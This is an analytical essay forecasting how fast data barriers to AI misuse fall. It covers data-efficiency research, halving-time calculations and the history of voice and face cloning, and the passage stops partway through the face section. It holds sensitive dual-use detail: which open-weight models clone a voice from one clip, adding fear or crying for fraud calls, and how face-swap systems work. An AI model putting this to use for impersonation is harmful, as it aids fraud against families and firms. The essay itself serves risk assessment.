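# Forecasting how fast data barriers to AI misuse fall

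## What a data barrier is and how its decline is measured

Some misuses of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on data about a particular target. To imitate a person's voice, for example, a program needs recordings of that person speaking. A program that needed twenty hours of clean speech would put few people at risk, because few apart from broadcasters and politicians have that much publicly available. Current programs need only a few seconds, so they can imitate almost anyone who has ever posted a video.

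The twenty-hour requirement is a data barrier, a protection that exists only because a misuse needs more source material than most attackers can get. Source material is the data about the target that an attacker must have, such as recordings, pictures or text. Data barriers have also protected faces, writing styles and some areas of biology, mostly by accident. Cryptographers face a related problem, since ciphers also become easier to break over time, and they have long retired ciphers by dates set in advance.

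How much source material an attack needs depends on the quality bar, the level a copy must reach to do harm. The bar varies with the use, so a voice that fools a worried relative on a bad line may still fail a bank's automated check. Some bars can be measured. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from a research group that follows AI trends, US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the rate was 54%, close to chance.

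### Why models need less source material

A model can work with little source material because it has already learned from other data. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data about other people or things, called the pooled data. For a voice model, this might be recordings of thousands of strangers reading aloud, from which the model learns what human voices have in common. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small, specific set of data, such as one person's recordings.

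Few-shot cloning copies a person from a handful of samples. Zero-shot cloning uses one short sample and no further training. The second term is a little confusing, because in language model research "zero-shot" means that the model gets no examples of the task, while a cloning program always needs at least one sample of the person it copies.

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much task-specific data pretraining can replace. They trained language models to predict Python code, some from scratch and others after pretraining on ordinary text. They then calculated how much extra Python a from-scratch model would have needed to match a pretrained model of the same size. For a pretrained model with 40 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 300,000 characters of Python, the extra amount was about a thousand times the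 Python it was trained on.

Hernandez and colleagues also extended their fitted curve to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. With a single character of Python, such a model would match one trained from scratch on about 370 million characters, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that figure by only 2.8. They call the estimate speculative because it extrapolates the curve by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data. If it is even roughly right, nearly all of the model's ability comes from pooled data, and the specific sample adds little.

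### A model of data and performance

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, offer a simple model of what happens when systems learn from less. Data efficiency, which other researchers call sample efficiency, is how well a system performs for a given amount of data. They write performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d, and they assume that more data always helps and that beyond some point each further addition helps less. An improvement in data efficiency replaces f with a higher curve, which can take one of three forms:

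- f(d + c), where c is greater than zero. Everyone in effect receives c extra units of data. Tucker and colleagues suggest this form for transfer learning, where data from one source improves performance on another task.
- f(a·d), where a is greater than one. Each unit of data becomes worth a units, for instance because better sensors collect it or because the system picks the most informative examples.
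- f(g(d)), where g(d) is always greater than d. This is the general form, and it covers the other two.

Each has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less data, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of data yields higher performance, so those who already had enough data get better results.

A made-up curve shows both. Let d be hours of recordings, let f(d) = d/(d + 10), and set the quality bar at two thirds. An attacker then needs 20 hours, since 20/30 is two thirds. Now suppose a rises from 1 to 10.

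| Hours held | Performance before | Performance with a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

Reaching the bar now takes 2 hours of speech instead of 20, which is the access effect. The performance effect appears along each row. In general, the data requirement falls from D to D/a, so an a of 7,200 would reduce 20 hours to 10 seconds. The number of people at risk would not necessarily grow in the same proportion, because it depends on how many people have between 2 and 20 hours of speech in public, which the curve doesn't show.

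In the additive form, the attacker again needs 2 hours when c = 18 hours, but none when c = 20. If c grows steadily, the requirement falls in a straight line to zero, whereas if a grows steadily, it shrinks by ever smaller amounts and never reaches zero. The two forms also differ in how much an extra hour of speech helps. For an attacker who holds 2 hours, a third hour adds about 0.06 to performance on the original curve, 0.08 with a = 10, and 0.01 with c = 18. So when pooled data supplies most of what an attacker needs, a person who keeps an extra hour of speech offline reduces the attacker's performance very little.

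Real pretraining seems to fit neither simple form. In the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues, the multiplier shrinks as the specific data grow, and ten times as much Python cuts it by a factor of about 6.6. Describing this requires the general form, with g(d) equal to d plus a term that rises slowly with d and with model size. The rule that g(d) exceeds d failed for small models with a great deal of Python, which did worse after pretraining than without it. This exception matters little here because attackers short of source material have little specific data.

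It is less clear whether pooled data can ever fully replace source material. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits an equation to results from a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. In this equation, even unlimited pretraining leaves a "transfer gap", and only data specific to the target can reduce the error it causes. A barrier would probably last longer where the target differs a lot from anything in the pooled data. According to the study, other equations might predict the results better.

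### More attackers and better defences

When a capability requires less data, it becomes easier to use for a bank's fraud team as well as for a fraudster. Tucker and colleagues accept that misuse becomes more likely as more actors gain a capability, and they call data efficiency "a crucial parameter in judging misuse potential". Their example is the deepfake, a synthetic video of a real person. They argue that deepfakes would be much less disruptive if they required thousands of hours of video, but one 2019 system needed as few as 32 frames. However, defenders also gain access to new tools, and existing defences improve. Software that finds security holes can help the owner repair them before release as well as help an intruder break in.

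The absolute gains in the table above understate how much the defender benefits. An attacker with 2 hours of recordings gains 0.50 in performance, while a defender with 200 hours gains only about 0.04. But if performance is the probability of getting one attempt right, the expected number of successes before the first error is p/(1 − p), which rises tenfold for both, from 0.2 to 2 for the attacker and from 20 to 200 for the defender. Tucker and colleagues make the same argument about data-rich companies, for which a small gain near the ceiling can be worth a lot, as it could be for a bank that screens millions of calls. However, a fraudster may need only one success, and the bank has to buy and install the improved detector before benefiting from it.

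Tucker and colleagues therefore conclude that the net effect varies by domain, depending on the balance between attack and defence, how quickly people adopt the defences, and whether attackers or defenders gain more as data efficiency rises. This seems right, but it means we cannot tell from the model alone whether a fallen barrier leads to more harm.

GovAI's paper *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes how AI capabilities spread as computing power is used more efficiently. After a large investor develops a new capability, there is usually only a short "critical period" before many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it. Meanwhile, large investors use the same efficiency gains to move further ahead. If data works the same way, well-resourced defenders would see a new capability first and have a limited time to prepare for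 its spread.

### Attempts to track data efficiency

A forecast requires a measured rate of decline, and none was available in 2020. Tucker and colleagues wrote that others had tracked machine learning performance over the years, but that they knew of no similar compilation for data efficiency.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) estimated how fast data needs fall in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Dorner used training curves from published papers to find how many samples each method needed to reach a fixed level of performance, then fitted a trend to the best result at each date. The number of samples needed halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. On simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received the exact state of the simulation, and every 4 to 9 months when it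 worked from images.

These rates are fast, but some of the progress may have come more from attention to sample efficiency than from new methods. Dorner notes that researchers made one existing method over ten times more sample-efficient when data was scarce just by adjusting its settings. A data barrier could fall the same way if attackers start to care about sample efficiency in a field where academics never did. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey that compares software progress in four domains, still uses Dorner's figure for reinforcement learning and describes all its doubling times as coarse approximations.

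For images the evidence points the other way. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and separated improvements that save computing power from improvements that save data. The computing power needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months. They found no discernible gain in effective data. I would not lean on that null result too heavily

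Most of the models in such a data set train on much the same photographs, and the paper reports that its data leave the effect of data scaling poorly identified. The term "data efficiency" can also mislead. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computing power needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, but it uses "data efficiency" to mean fewer passes over the same images, so an attacker would still need every image.

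Recent work on text shows large gains in data efficiency when computing power is not a constraint. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that their best recipe needs 5.17 times less text than their baseline. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reach a factor of 12.9. They trained many versions of a model on the same 100 million tokens (word fragments), with each version learning partly from its predecessor, and combined the predictions. They found that a reference recipe needed about 1.29 billion tokens, or 12.9 times as many, to reach the same prediction error.

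Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* questions whether training across the field has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, since most of the improvement came from more and better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. This dispute matters less for a data barrier than it might seem, because enlarging and improving the pooled data raises c and reduces the source material an attacker needs, even if the learning method is no better than before.

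None of these studies measures how many recordings or pictures of a particular person an attacker needs, so a forecaster working on voices or faces has to assemble a data series from individual papers.

### The halving time

The natural summary of such a series is the halving time, the time in which the source material needed for a fixed quality bar falls by half. If the requirement is D0 at the start and D1 after a time t, then

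halving time = t · ln 2 / ln(D0/D1)

Dividing ln(D0/D1) by ln 2 gives the number of halvings between the two measurements, and dividing t by that number gives the halving time. A fall from 20 hours to 2 hours in three years is 3.3 halvings, or one every 10.8 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses doublings per year instead. It converts a 280-fold fall in cost over two years to about 4.1 doublings a year, or a halving time of roughly three months.

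The formula gives the wrong halving time if the quality bar changes between measurements. On the made-up curve above, a bar of two thirds takes 20 hours and a bar of one half takes 10. If the later study uses the lower bar, it will report 1 hour instead of 2, and the calculated halving time will be 8.3 months instead of 10.8, though the technology is the same. The choice of bar affects the result even when the bar stays fixed. Dorner's Atari figure is 10 or 11 months against the weaker reference scores and 18 months against the strongest. For computing power, Erdil and Besiroglu show that an earlier estimate of the pace of progress could vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a hard one.

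In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest, entrants try to get the lowest prediction error from 100 million tokens. The record fell from 3.402 on 26 February 2026 to 3.001 on 23 April. On the reference curve of Mandal and colleagues, those errors correspond to multipliers of about 3.9 and 12.1, which give a halving time of 34 days under the formula. This figure is a poor basis for extrapolation because the contest had only just opened, and the June multiplier of 12.9 is barely higher than April's. More importantly, the two multipliers are measured at different levels of error, so their ratio measures a fall in required data only if the gain is the same at every level, as in the form f(a·d). The multiplier also depends on the test. The model with a multiplier of 12.9 on prediction error has one of 19.9 on a set of science questions.

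The other problem is that the requirement cannot fall below one sample. At 10.8 months per halving, 20 hours of speech would shrink to 10 seconds in a little under twelve years. Ten halvings later, the formula gives a hundredth of a second, too short to contain a word. Dorner encountered this limit with a simulated walking task whose requirement halved every five months. The trend implied that a program would master the task from a single sample within six and a half years, and Dorner concluded that the exponential had to break down rather soon. Once a requirement reaches one sample, further progress improves the copies made from that sample, and the amount of data needed no longer measures that progress.

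## Voice cloning: from hours of recordings to a few seconds

Voice cloning produces new speech in a particular person's voice, usually from typed text. In 2017, building a synthetic voice could take about 20 hours of recordings of one speaker. By the end of 2018, two research groups had made recognisable copies from a few seconds of audio, although software could still distinguish the copies from the real speaker. The amount of audio needed has hardly changed since then, and most of the progress has been in the quality of the copies.

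### One model per speaker, then a shared model

A single-speaker model learns how letters map to sounds, how sentences rise and fall, and what the person's voice is like, all from one person's recordings. Only the last is specific to the speaker. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) put the requirement for such a model at about 20 hours of recordings. A model trained on 108 speakers together needed only about 20 minutes from each, or 36 hours in total, because what it learned about English from one speaker applied to all of them.

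In a shared model, nearly all the parameters serve every speaker, and a short list of numbers, the speaker embedding, selects the voice. One way to add a new voice is to fine-tune the model on recordings of that person and their transcripts. Arık and colleagues tried adjusting either the embedding alone (128 numbers) or the whole model (about 25 million parameters). They compared both with a speaker encoder, a second network that predicts the embedding directly from a clip, with no further training and no transcript. In one version of the encoder method, they trained the encoder and the speech model together beforehand. Their pooled data was 820 hours of speech from 2,484 people.

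Online raters then scored the clones out of 5 for naturalness and out of 4 for similarity to the target.

| Method | Time to clone | Naturalness, 1 clip | Naturalness, 10 clips | Similarity, 1 clip | Similarity, 10 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the embedding | about 8 hours | 2.27 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Fine-tune the whole model | 0.5 to 5 minutes | 2.32 | 3.16 | 2.59 | 3.16 |
| Speaker encoder | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.48 | 2.85 |
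| Speaker encoder with joint training | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 2.93 | 2.99 | 2.59 | 2.77 |

Real recordings scored 4.66 for naturalness and 3.91 for similarity, while recordings of two different people scored 1.52 for similarity. All of these clones therefore scored well below real recordings.

With one clip, the encoder produced more natural speech than fine-tuning did, and the differences in similarity were within or close to the margin of error. An attacker with very little source material therefore lost almost nothing by skipping fine-tuning. With ten clips, fine-tuning the whole model did better on both measures. Extra clips helped the encoder much less than they helped fine-tuning, and the naturalness of its speech barely changed between one clip and ten. This is the pattern to expect when pooled data supplies most of what a system needs.

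### How a speaker encoder works

In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built a system from three separately trained networks. They trained one of them, the encoder, on the different task of speaker verification, or deciding whether two recordings come from the same person.

1. The encoder receives the clip as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. It works through the clip in overlapping windows of 0.8 seconds, produces 256 numbers for each window, and averages them into one vector for the whole clip.
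2. The synthesiser takes the vector and the new text and produces a new spectrogram.
3. The vocoder turns that spectrogram into a sound wave.

During training, the encoder learns to map recordings of the same person to vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and recordings of different people to vectors that point in different directions, regardless of the words or background noise. After that, the system can represent a new voice with a new vector, without changing the networks.

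The separation also changes the kind of data developers need. The synthesiser needs clean speech with transcripts, and Jia and colleagues trained it on 436 hours. The encoder needs only speech labelled by speaker, so they could train it on 36 million voice-search recordings from 18,000 people, or roughly 39,000 hours at the median length of 3.9 seconds.

They then varied the encoder's training data while keeping the target's clip at about 5 seconds. Raters scored the clones' similarity to the target at 2.23 out of 5 with 1,200 training speakers, 2.43 with 2,400, 2.54 with 8,400 and 3.03 with 18,000. The clones improved by 0.8 points with no more speech from the target. The number of speakers was not the only thing that changed, though, since the largest set came from a different source and the encoder trained on the smallest set used a smaller network.

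Even with the best encoder, clones did not fully match the original voice. On a cleaner set of recordings, they scored 3.28 for similarity, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person and 2.25 for two different people of the same sex. In another test, Jia and colleagues enrolled ten real speakers and their ten clones in a verification system as twenty separate people. The system distinguished the twenty voices with an error rate of only 2.86%, because clones of a voice resembled one another more than they resembled the original. The researchers concluded that the clones did not match the speakers "well enough to be confusable with a real speaker". They also noted that such a small vector limits how much a system can gain from longer recordings.

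### Continuing a clip as if it were text

Microsoft's VALL-E treats speech the way a language model treats text (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*). It starts with a codec, a program that compresses audio. The codec splits each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024. A 3-second clip becomes 1,800 codes, which can hold far more detail than one short vector.

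To clone a voice, the user supplies the clip, its transcript and the new text. The model predicts which codes would come next if the same speaker continued with the new text. One network generates the first code of each frame in sequence, and these codes set the timing and much of the speaker's identity. A second network fills in each frame's other seven codes, and the codec turns all the codes back into sound.

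The model learns to copy voices without being instructed to imitate anyone. It was trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, in which each second of speech nearly always has the same voice and room as the one before. Copying the voice is therefore a good way to predict what comes next. When Wang, Chen and colleagues withheld the clip's codes from the first network, an automatic voice-similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

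The model also reproduced the speaker's emotion and the room's echo. That could help a fraudster, since speech cloned from a voicemail would tend to sound like a real voicemail.

Newer systems often work without the transcript. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three current methods: continuing a clip with its transcript, reducing the clip to a vector, and supplying the clip's codes without a transcript. The paper's own open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, normally uses a vector but can also continue a clip. In English, continuation slightly raised similarity, from 0.700 to 0.715, but raised the share of wrong words from 1.49% to 1.68%.

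Attackers can use more recordings when voice cloning doesn't require a transcript. Confucius4-TTS covers 14 languages and can use a recording in one to generate speech in another with the same voice. An attacker therefore no longer needs a recording of a target speaking English to fake the target's voice in English.

### From the target to the pool

Two other 2026 systems in the table below are also open-weight. *PilotTTS* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Alibaba's mapping division, and *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Zyphra that is small enough for a phone. The table also includes OpenAI's Voice Engine, previewed in March 2024, which worked from a single 15-second sample.

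| Year | System | Speech from the target | Pooled speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Single-speaker models | about 20 hours | none |
| 2017 | Model shared by 108 speakers | about 20 minutes each | about 36 hours in all |
| 2018 | Arık and colleagues | 1 to 10 clips | 820 hours |
| 2018 | Jia and colleagues | about 5 seconds | 436 hours, plus about 39,000 for the encoder |
| 2023 | VALL-E | 3 seconds | 60,000 hours |
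| 2024 | Voice Engine | 15 seconds | not published |
| 2026 | PilotTTS | one short clip | about 200,000 hours |
| 2026 | Confucius4-TTS | one short clip | about 500,000 hours |
| 2026 | ZONOS3-Mini | one short clip | 6.1 million hours |

The entries before 2026 in this table are useful mainly for showing the trend. Arık and colleagues counted clips rather than seconds. The median clip in the collection they used is 3.3 seconds long, so ten clips make about half a minute.

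The recorded speech required fell from 20 hours to 5 seconds in about a year, a factor of 14,400, or nearly 14 halvings. Over the next five years it fell from 5 seconds to 3. Neither drop gives a usable halving time, because the systems did not meet the same standard of quality. The 20-hour systems were built to sound good, and the 5-second clones of 2018 could not pass for the real speaker. For a standard such as "passes for the real person", a few seconds became enough only later, and the year depends on which test one accepts.

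Meanwhile, the pool of training speech grew. PilotTTS, which can copy a voice from one clip, learned from about 10,000 times as much speech as a single-speaker model from 2017. More pooled speech does not always make the copy closer. When Li and colleagues trained a version on a cleaned 60,000-hour subset, its similarity score in English was 0.816, against 0.815 for the full model. The full model was better at pronunciation, getting 1.50% of words wrong instead of 1.94%.

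Once a developer has collected the pool of speech and trained a model on it, an attacker can use the model without collecting the pool again. Li and colleagues collected their speech from public sources, cleaned it with publicly available tools and released the finished model. ZONOS3-Mini generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone, with the first sound in under 0.8 seconds. Someone who runs a downloaded model can also ignore the consent checks that some voice companies apply.

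For source material, quality now matters more than quantity. ElevenLabs' *How many voice samples should I upload for Instant Voice Cloning?*, guidance from a large commercial provider, reports excellent results from 30 seconds of audio and worse results from some users who supplied 10 minutes. It reports little improvement beyond 2 or 3 minutes and ranks audio quality above every other factor. Longer recordings are still useful for fine-tuning. In *JoyVoice*, JD's SpeechTeam (2025) fine-tuned a model on five chosen speakers, using 2 to 3 hours of audio from each. But this refines the voice more than a fraudster usually needs.

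People whose accents or dialects are rare in the training data kept some protection for longer. Jia and colleagues trained their encoder only on North American accents, and it sometimes gave British speakers the wrong accent. Wang, Chen and colleagues also reported weaker results for accents that are rare in audiobooks. Developers have since worked on this gap. PilotTTS, for example, was trained on 16,000 hours of recordings in 14 Chinese dialects. Cloning a voice from one language into another remains unreliable for some language pairs. When the open-weight model OmniVoice generated Chinese speech in a voice taken from a Japanese clip, it got more than half of the characters wrong, while Confucius4-TTS got about 5% wrong on the same test.

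### Similarity scores and word error rates

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on two automatic measures. For the word error rate, speech recognition software transcribes the clone, and the developers count the words that are wrong, missing or added, as a share of the words in the script. For speaker similarity, a verification network turns the clone and a real recording into vectors a and b and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

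similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Two real recordings of the same person score below 1 because people never speak exactly the same way twice and microphones differ, so the score for real pairs is the natural reference point. In 2023, VALL-E scored 0.580, against 0.754 for real pairs, and its word error rate was 5.9%, against 2.2% for real speech.

By 2026 that gap had mostly closed. The figures below are for the English part of Seed-TTS-eval, a common test. That part has 1,088 samples from volunteers' recordings. The row for real speech comes from *JoyVoice* and the others from Wang, Wang and colleagues. Both reports give the same scores for an older system, Seed-TTS, which suggests that their figures are comparable.

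| Speech | Word error rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.14% | 0.734 |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.70% | 0.752 |
| OmniVoice | 1.62% | 0.740 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.24% | 0.714 |
| Confucius4-TTS | 1.49% | 0.700 |
| FishAudio S2 | 1.79% | 0.643 |

A clone can score higher than a real recording without being more authentic, because it imitates one particular clip, including the microphone and background, while a second real recording may differ in both. Similarly, a low word error rate means that the clone speaks clearly, and volunteers reading into a laptop often don't.

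The type of recording matters as well. On a test in dozens of languages, ZONOS3-Mini scored 81.2 out of 100 for similarity, and real recordings scored 73.8. Its lead came entirely from clean read speech, where it scored 83.4 and real recordings scored 70.7. On recordings collected "in the wild", which are closer to what an attacker would find online, it scored 77.3 and real recordings scored 79.3. Clark and colleagues also used the test's scoring networks in the last stage of training, which risks overfitting to the test. This explains only a small part of the result, since the overall score was already 79.8 before that stage.

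Scores from different verification networks cannot be compared. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) added voice cloning to a model that generates video with sound. They scored one set of clones with three networks and got 0.766, 0.944 and 0.866. The ranking of systems also changed, with IndexTTS2 scoring higher than XTTS-v2 on two of the networks and lower on the third.

The choice of network can also decide whether a clone scores higher than real speech. *JoyVoice* lists one version of the open-weight model CosyVoice 3 at 0.695 on one network, where real recordings score 0.734, and at 0.783 on another, where real recordings score 0.742. I would not rank PilotTTS against the table above, although its 0.815 looks like the best English result on Seed-TTS-eval, because Li and colleagues describe their measure only as the cosine similarity between speaker embeddings and don't name the network.

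More fundamentally, these scores may not match how similar voices sound to people. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained verification networks under 35 conditions and compared their scores with human ratings of how alike 16,905 pairs of different speakers sounded. Networks that were better at verification were no better at matching the human ratings. The correlation between a network's error rate and its agreement with listeners was only 0.07. The study used real voices, not clones, but it is a good reason not to treat a high similarity score as proof that a clone would fool a relative.

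The score applies more directly to automated checks, because a bank's voice login makes much the same comparison. Clones that score about as well as real recordings are a serious problem for such logins, and US federal standards no longer allow voice as a login method.

### What listeners can tell

In early listening tests, VALL-E's clones already came close to real speech. Six native speakers rated how much each voice resembled the target speaker's, giving the clones 4.38 out of 5 and real recordings 4.5. On a second set of recordings, with more varied accents, the gap was wider, at 3.81 against 4.29. Twelve listeners also compared naturalness, and on the second set their ratings showed no significant difference between clones and real speech. Wang, Chen and colleagues attributed this partly to short sentences and to noise in some of the real recordings. A year later, *VALL-E 2* (2024) described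 its model as the first zero-shot system to reach human parity.

Such tests measure whether a clone sounds good, but a fraudster needs it to deceive people. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested this more directly in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). When participants compared a clone with a recording of the real person, they judged the two to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

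Those participants knew that some of the voices might be artificial. Someone who answers a call that seems to come from a frightened relative has no such warning, and a phone line removes some of the detail that might reveal a clone. The 80% figure is probably more relevant for judging whether a clone could fool a relative, although strangers' voices are a different test from a voice someone has known for years.

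The 2026 tests mostly compare systems with one another. Wang, Wang and colleagues had fluent speakers blindly rank six systems on cross-language clips. Confucius4-TTS came first for voice similarity in all four language pairs, ahead of VoxCPM2 and OmniVoice, which both beat it on the automatic score in the table above. The tasks differ, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other, but they fit the finding that automatic scores and human listeners can disagree. The ranking included no real recordings, so it cannot show how often any of the six systems would deceive a listener.

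Fraud calls also depend on emotion. Li and colleagues had people judge whether PilotTTS could add a chosen emotion while keeping the speaker's voice. It succeeded in 83.2% of attempts at fear and 90.5% at sadness. The success rate for crying was lower, at 61.9%, and there people judged only whether the crying was convincing enough to count. A caller impersonating a distressed daughter therefore no longer needs a recording of her in distress.

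### Fraud with cloned voices

In an early theft, reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2019, the head of a British energy firm transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI software. Senior executives give speeches and interviews, so a fraudster could have found far more recordings of this man than of most people, and the old data barrier would have protected him less.

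By March 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was warning families that a scammer could clone a relative's voice from a short clip posted online, then use it to call and ask for money for a fake emergency.

It is hard to establish how much money people lose to voice cloning. The FTC recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that total covers impostors of every kind, including those who send texts and emails or use their own voices. A separate category for cloned voices would not solve the problem, because it would depend on victims knowing that the voice was cloned. If people recognise an AI-generated voice only about 60% of the time when asked to listen for one, many victims will report a call from an impostor without learning that the voice was a clone.

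## Face cloning: from thousands of frames to one photograph

Face cloning produces new pictures or video of a real person's face. Like voice cloning, it once needed a lot of material about each target. In 2017, researchers used 14 hours of footage of Barack Obama to make a convincing video of him speaking, and the first widely used face-swapping programs needed hundreds or thousands of photographs. By the end of 2019, researchers could animate a face from one photograph, though the resulting videos were small and often flawed. Most of the progress since then has been in quality and speed.

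A few minutes of video could meet the old requirement of thousands of pictures. Video usually has 25 or 30 frames a second, so five minutes can contain 9,000 pictures of a face. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) describes a case in which someone took thousands of images of a young German blogger's face from a single hair tutorial. The requirement therefore protected people who posted videos of themselves much less than it protected people who didn't.

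### A separate network for each face

Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman turned recordings of Obama's voice into video of him saying the words (*Synthesizing Obama*, 2017). They collected 17 hours of his weekly addresses, or about 1.9 million frames, and trained a network on 14 of those hours to predict the shape of his mouth from the sound. Their software then built the lower half of his face from frames with similar mouth shapes and blended it into a real video.

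Suwajanakorn and colleagues also trained the network on 3 minutes, 1 hour and 7 hours of footage. The lip movements improved at every step, even from 7 hours to 14, so more footage would probably have helped. Suwajanakorn called such algorithms "very data hungry" in the University of Washington's *Lip-syncing Obama* (2017).

Most English speakers move their lips in similar ways to make the same sounds, so much of what the network learned was not specific to Obama. *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (2020) describes a system that took mouth movements from a large store of video of another person. It needed only 3 minutes of video of Obama, and its developers judged its mouth movements more plausible than those of the 2017 system. A fall from 14 hours to 3 minutes in 40 months is about eight halvings, or one every five months. This comparison is better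 than most because both systems did much the same task with the same man, but it rests on only two systems and on the later team's opinion of both.

The first face-swapping programs appeared in autumn 2017. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) explains how they worked. An encoder network compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from the list. The programs trained one encoder on the faces of two people, A and B, with a separate decoder for each. Because the encoder serves both people, it mostly records the expression, position and lighting of a face, and each decoder adds one person's features. Passing a picture of A through the encoder and then through B's decoder produces B's face with A's expression.

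B's decoder learns what B looks like only from pictures of B, so it needs pictures from many angles, with many expressions and in different light. The survey *Deepfake Detection using Biological Features* (2023) says training requires hundreds or even thousands of photographs of both people. Training took several days on ordinary processors, and the trained model worked only for that pair.

Swapping faces in still images needed less data. In *Fast Face-swap Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Korshunova, Shi and colleagues (2016) trained one network to insert Nicolas Cage's face into photographs and another to insert Taylor Swift's, using about 60 pictures of each. Both networks also learned from more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The swaps worked better on faces seen from the front than from the side, possibly because most pictures online show people from the front. The variety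 of pictures therefore mattered as well as the number, since 60 frontal portraits would show little of a person's profile.

### A generator trained on many people

*Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) describes a system trained on videos of thousands of people before it received any pictures of the target. In each round of training, the system received eight frames from a video of one person and an outline of the face in another frame of the same video, showing the position of the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. It then had to draw that other frame. This taught it how faces in general change as people turn and talk.

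One network in the system reduces the pictures of a person to a vector of 512 numbers, much as a speaker encoder does for a voice. A second network, the generator, draws the face from the vector and an outline. For a new person, the system can use the vector without further training, which takes less than a tenth of a second for one picture. It can also fine-tune the generator on the available pictures, which takes about 44 seconds for one picture and four and a half minutes for 32. Fine-tuning depended on the earlier training. Zakharov and colleagues got no plausible images when they set the values specific to the new person at random instead of predicting them from the pictures.

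They then measured how quality depends on the amount of source material. They showed people three pictures of the same person, two real and one generated, and asked them to find the fake. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers, so a lower figure means a better clone.

| Pictures of the target | Vector only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, smaller pool |
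|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 46% | 62% |
| 8 | 40% | 39% | 62% |
| 32 | 38% | 33% | 61% |

If people who cannot tell the difference guess at random, 43% correct answers means they actually recognised only about 15% of the fakes. That share falls below 10% with eight pictures and fine-tuning, and to about zero with 32. Fine-tuning is slightly worse than the vector alone with one picture but clearly better with 32. Arık and colleagues had found a similar pattern for the naturalness of cloned voices.

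The last column is for a version trained on a collection with about a tenth as many videos. In that version, 32 times as many pictures of the target made almost no difference. With one picture, training on the larger collection reduced correct answers from 62% to 46%. Having about ten times as many training videos therefore helped far more than having 32 times as many pictures of the target. The comparison is rough, because the two collections also differ in resolution and frame rate, and the tests used different videos.

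The 2019 test does not show that 32 frames were enough for a deceptive video, because it used still pictures 224 pixels wide and took the outlines from other moments in the target's own video. An impostor would have to supply the outlines from another face, and Zakharov and colleagues report that this made the person look noticeably different. Their system also could not control where the eyes looked.

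### One picture and no further training

Other systems use one picture without any fine-tuning. *FSNet* (2018) describes a network that trains on a large collection of faces and can then swap a face into a still image using a single photograph of that face. *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation* (Siarohin, Lathuilière and colleagues, 2020) describes a method from 2019 that makes a photograph follow the movements in a video of someone else. Some earlier methods needed hours of labelled video of each person.

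The method finds key points in the photograph and in each video frame, estimates how every part should move, and warps the photograph to match. It also estimates which parts of the new frame the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth behind closed lips. The generator fills these in from what it has learned about other people.

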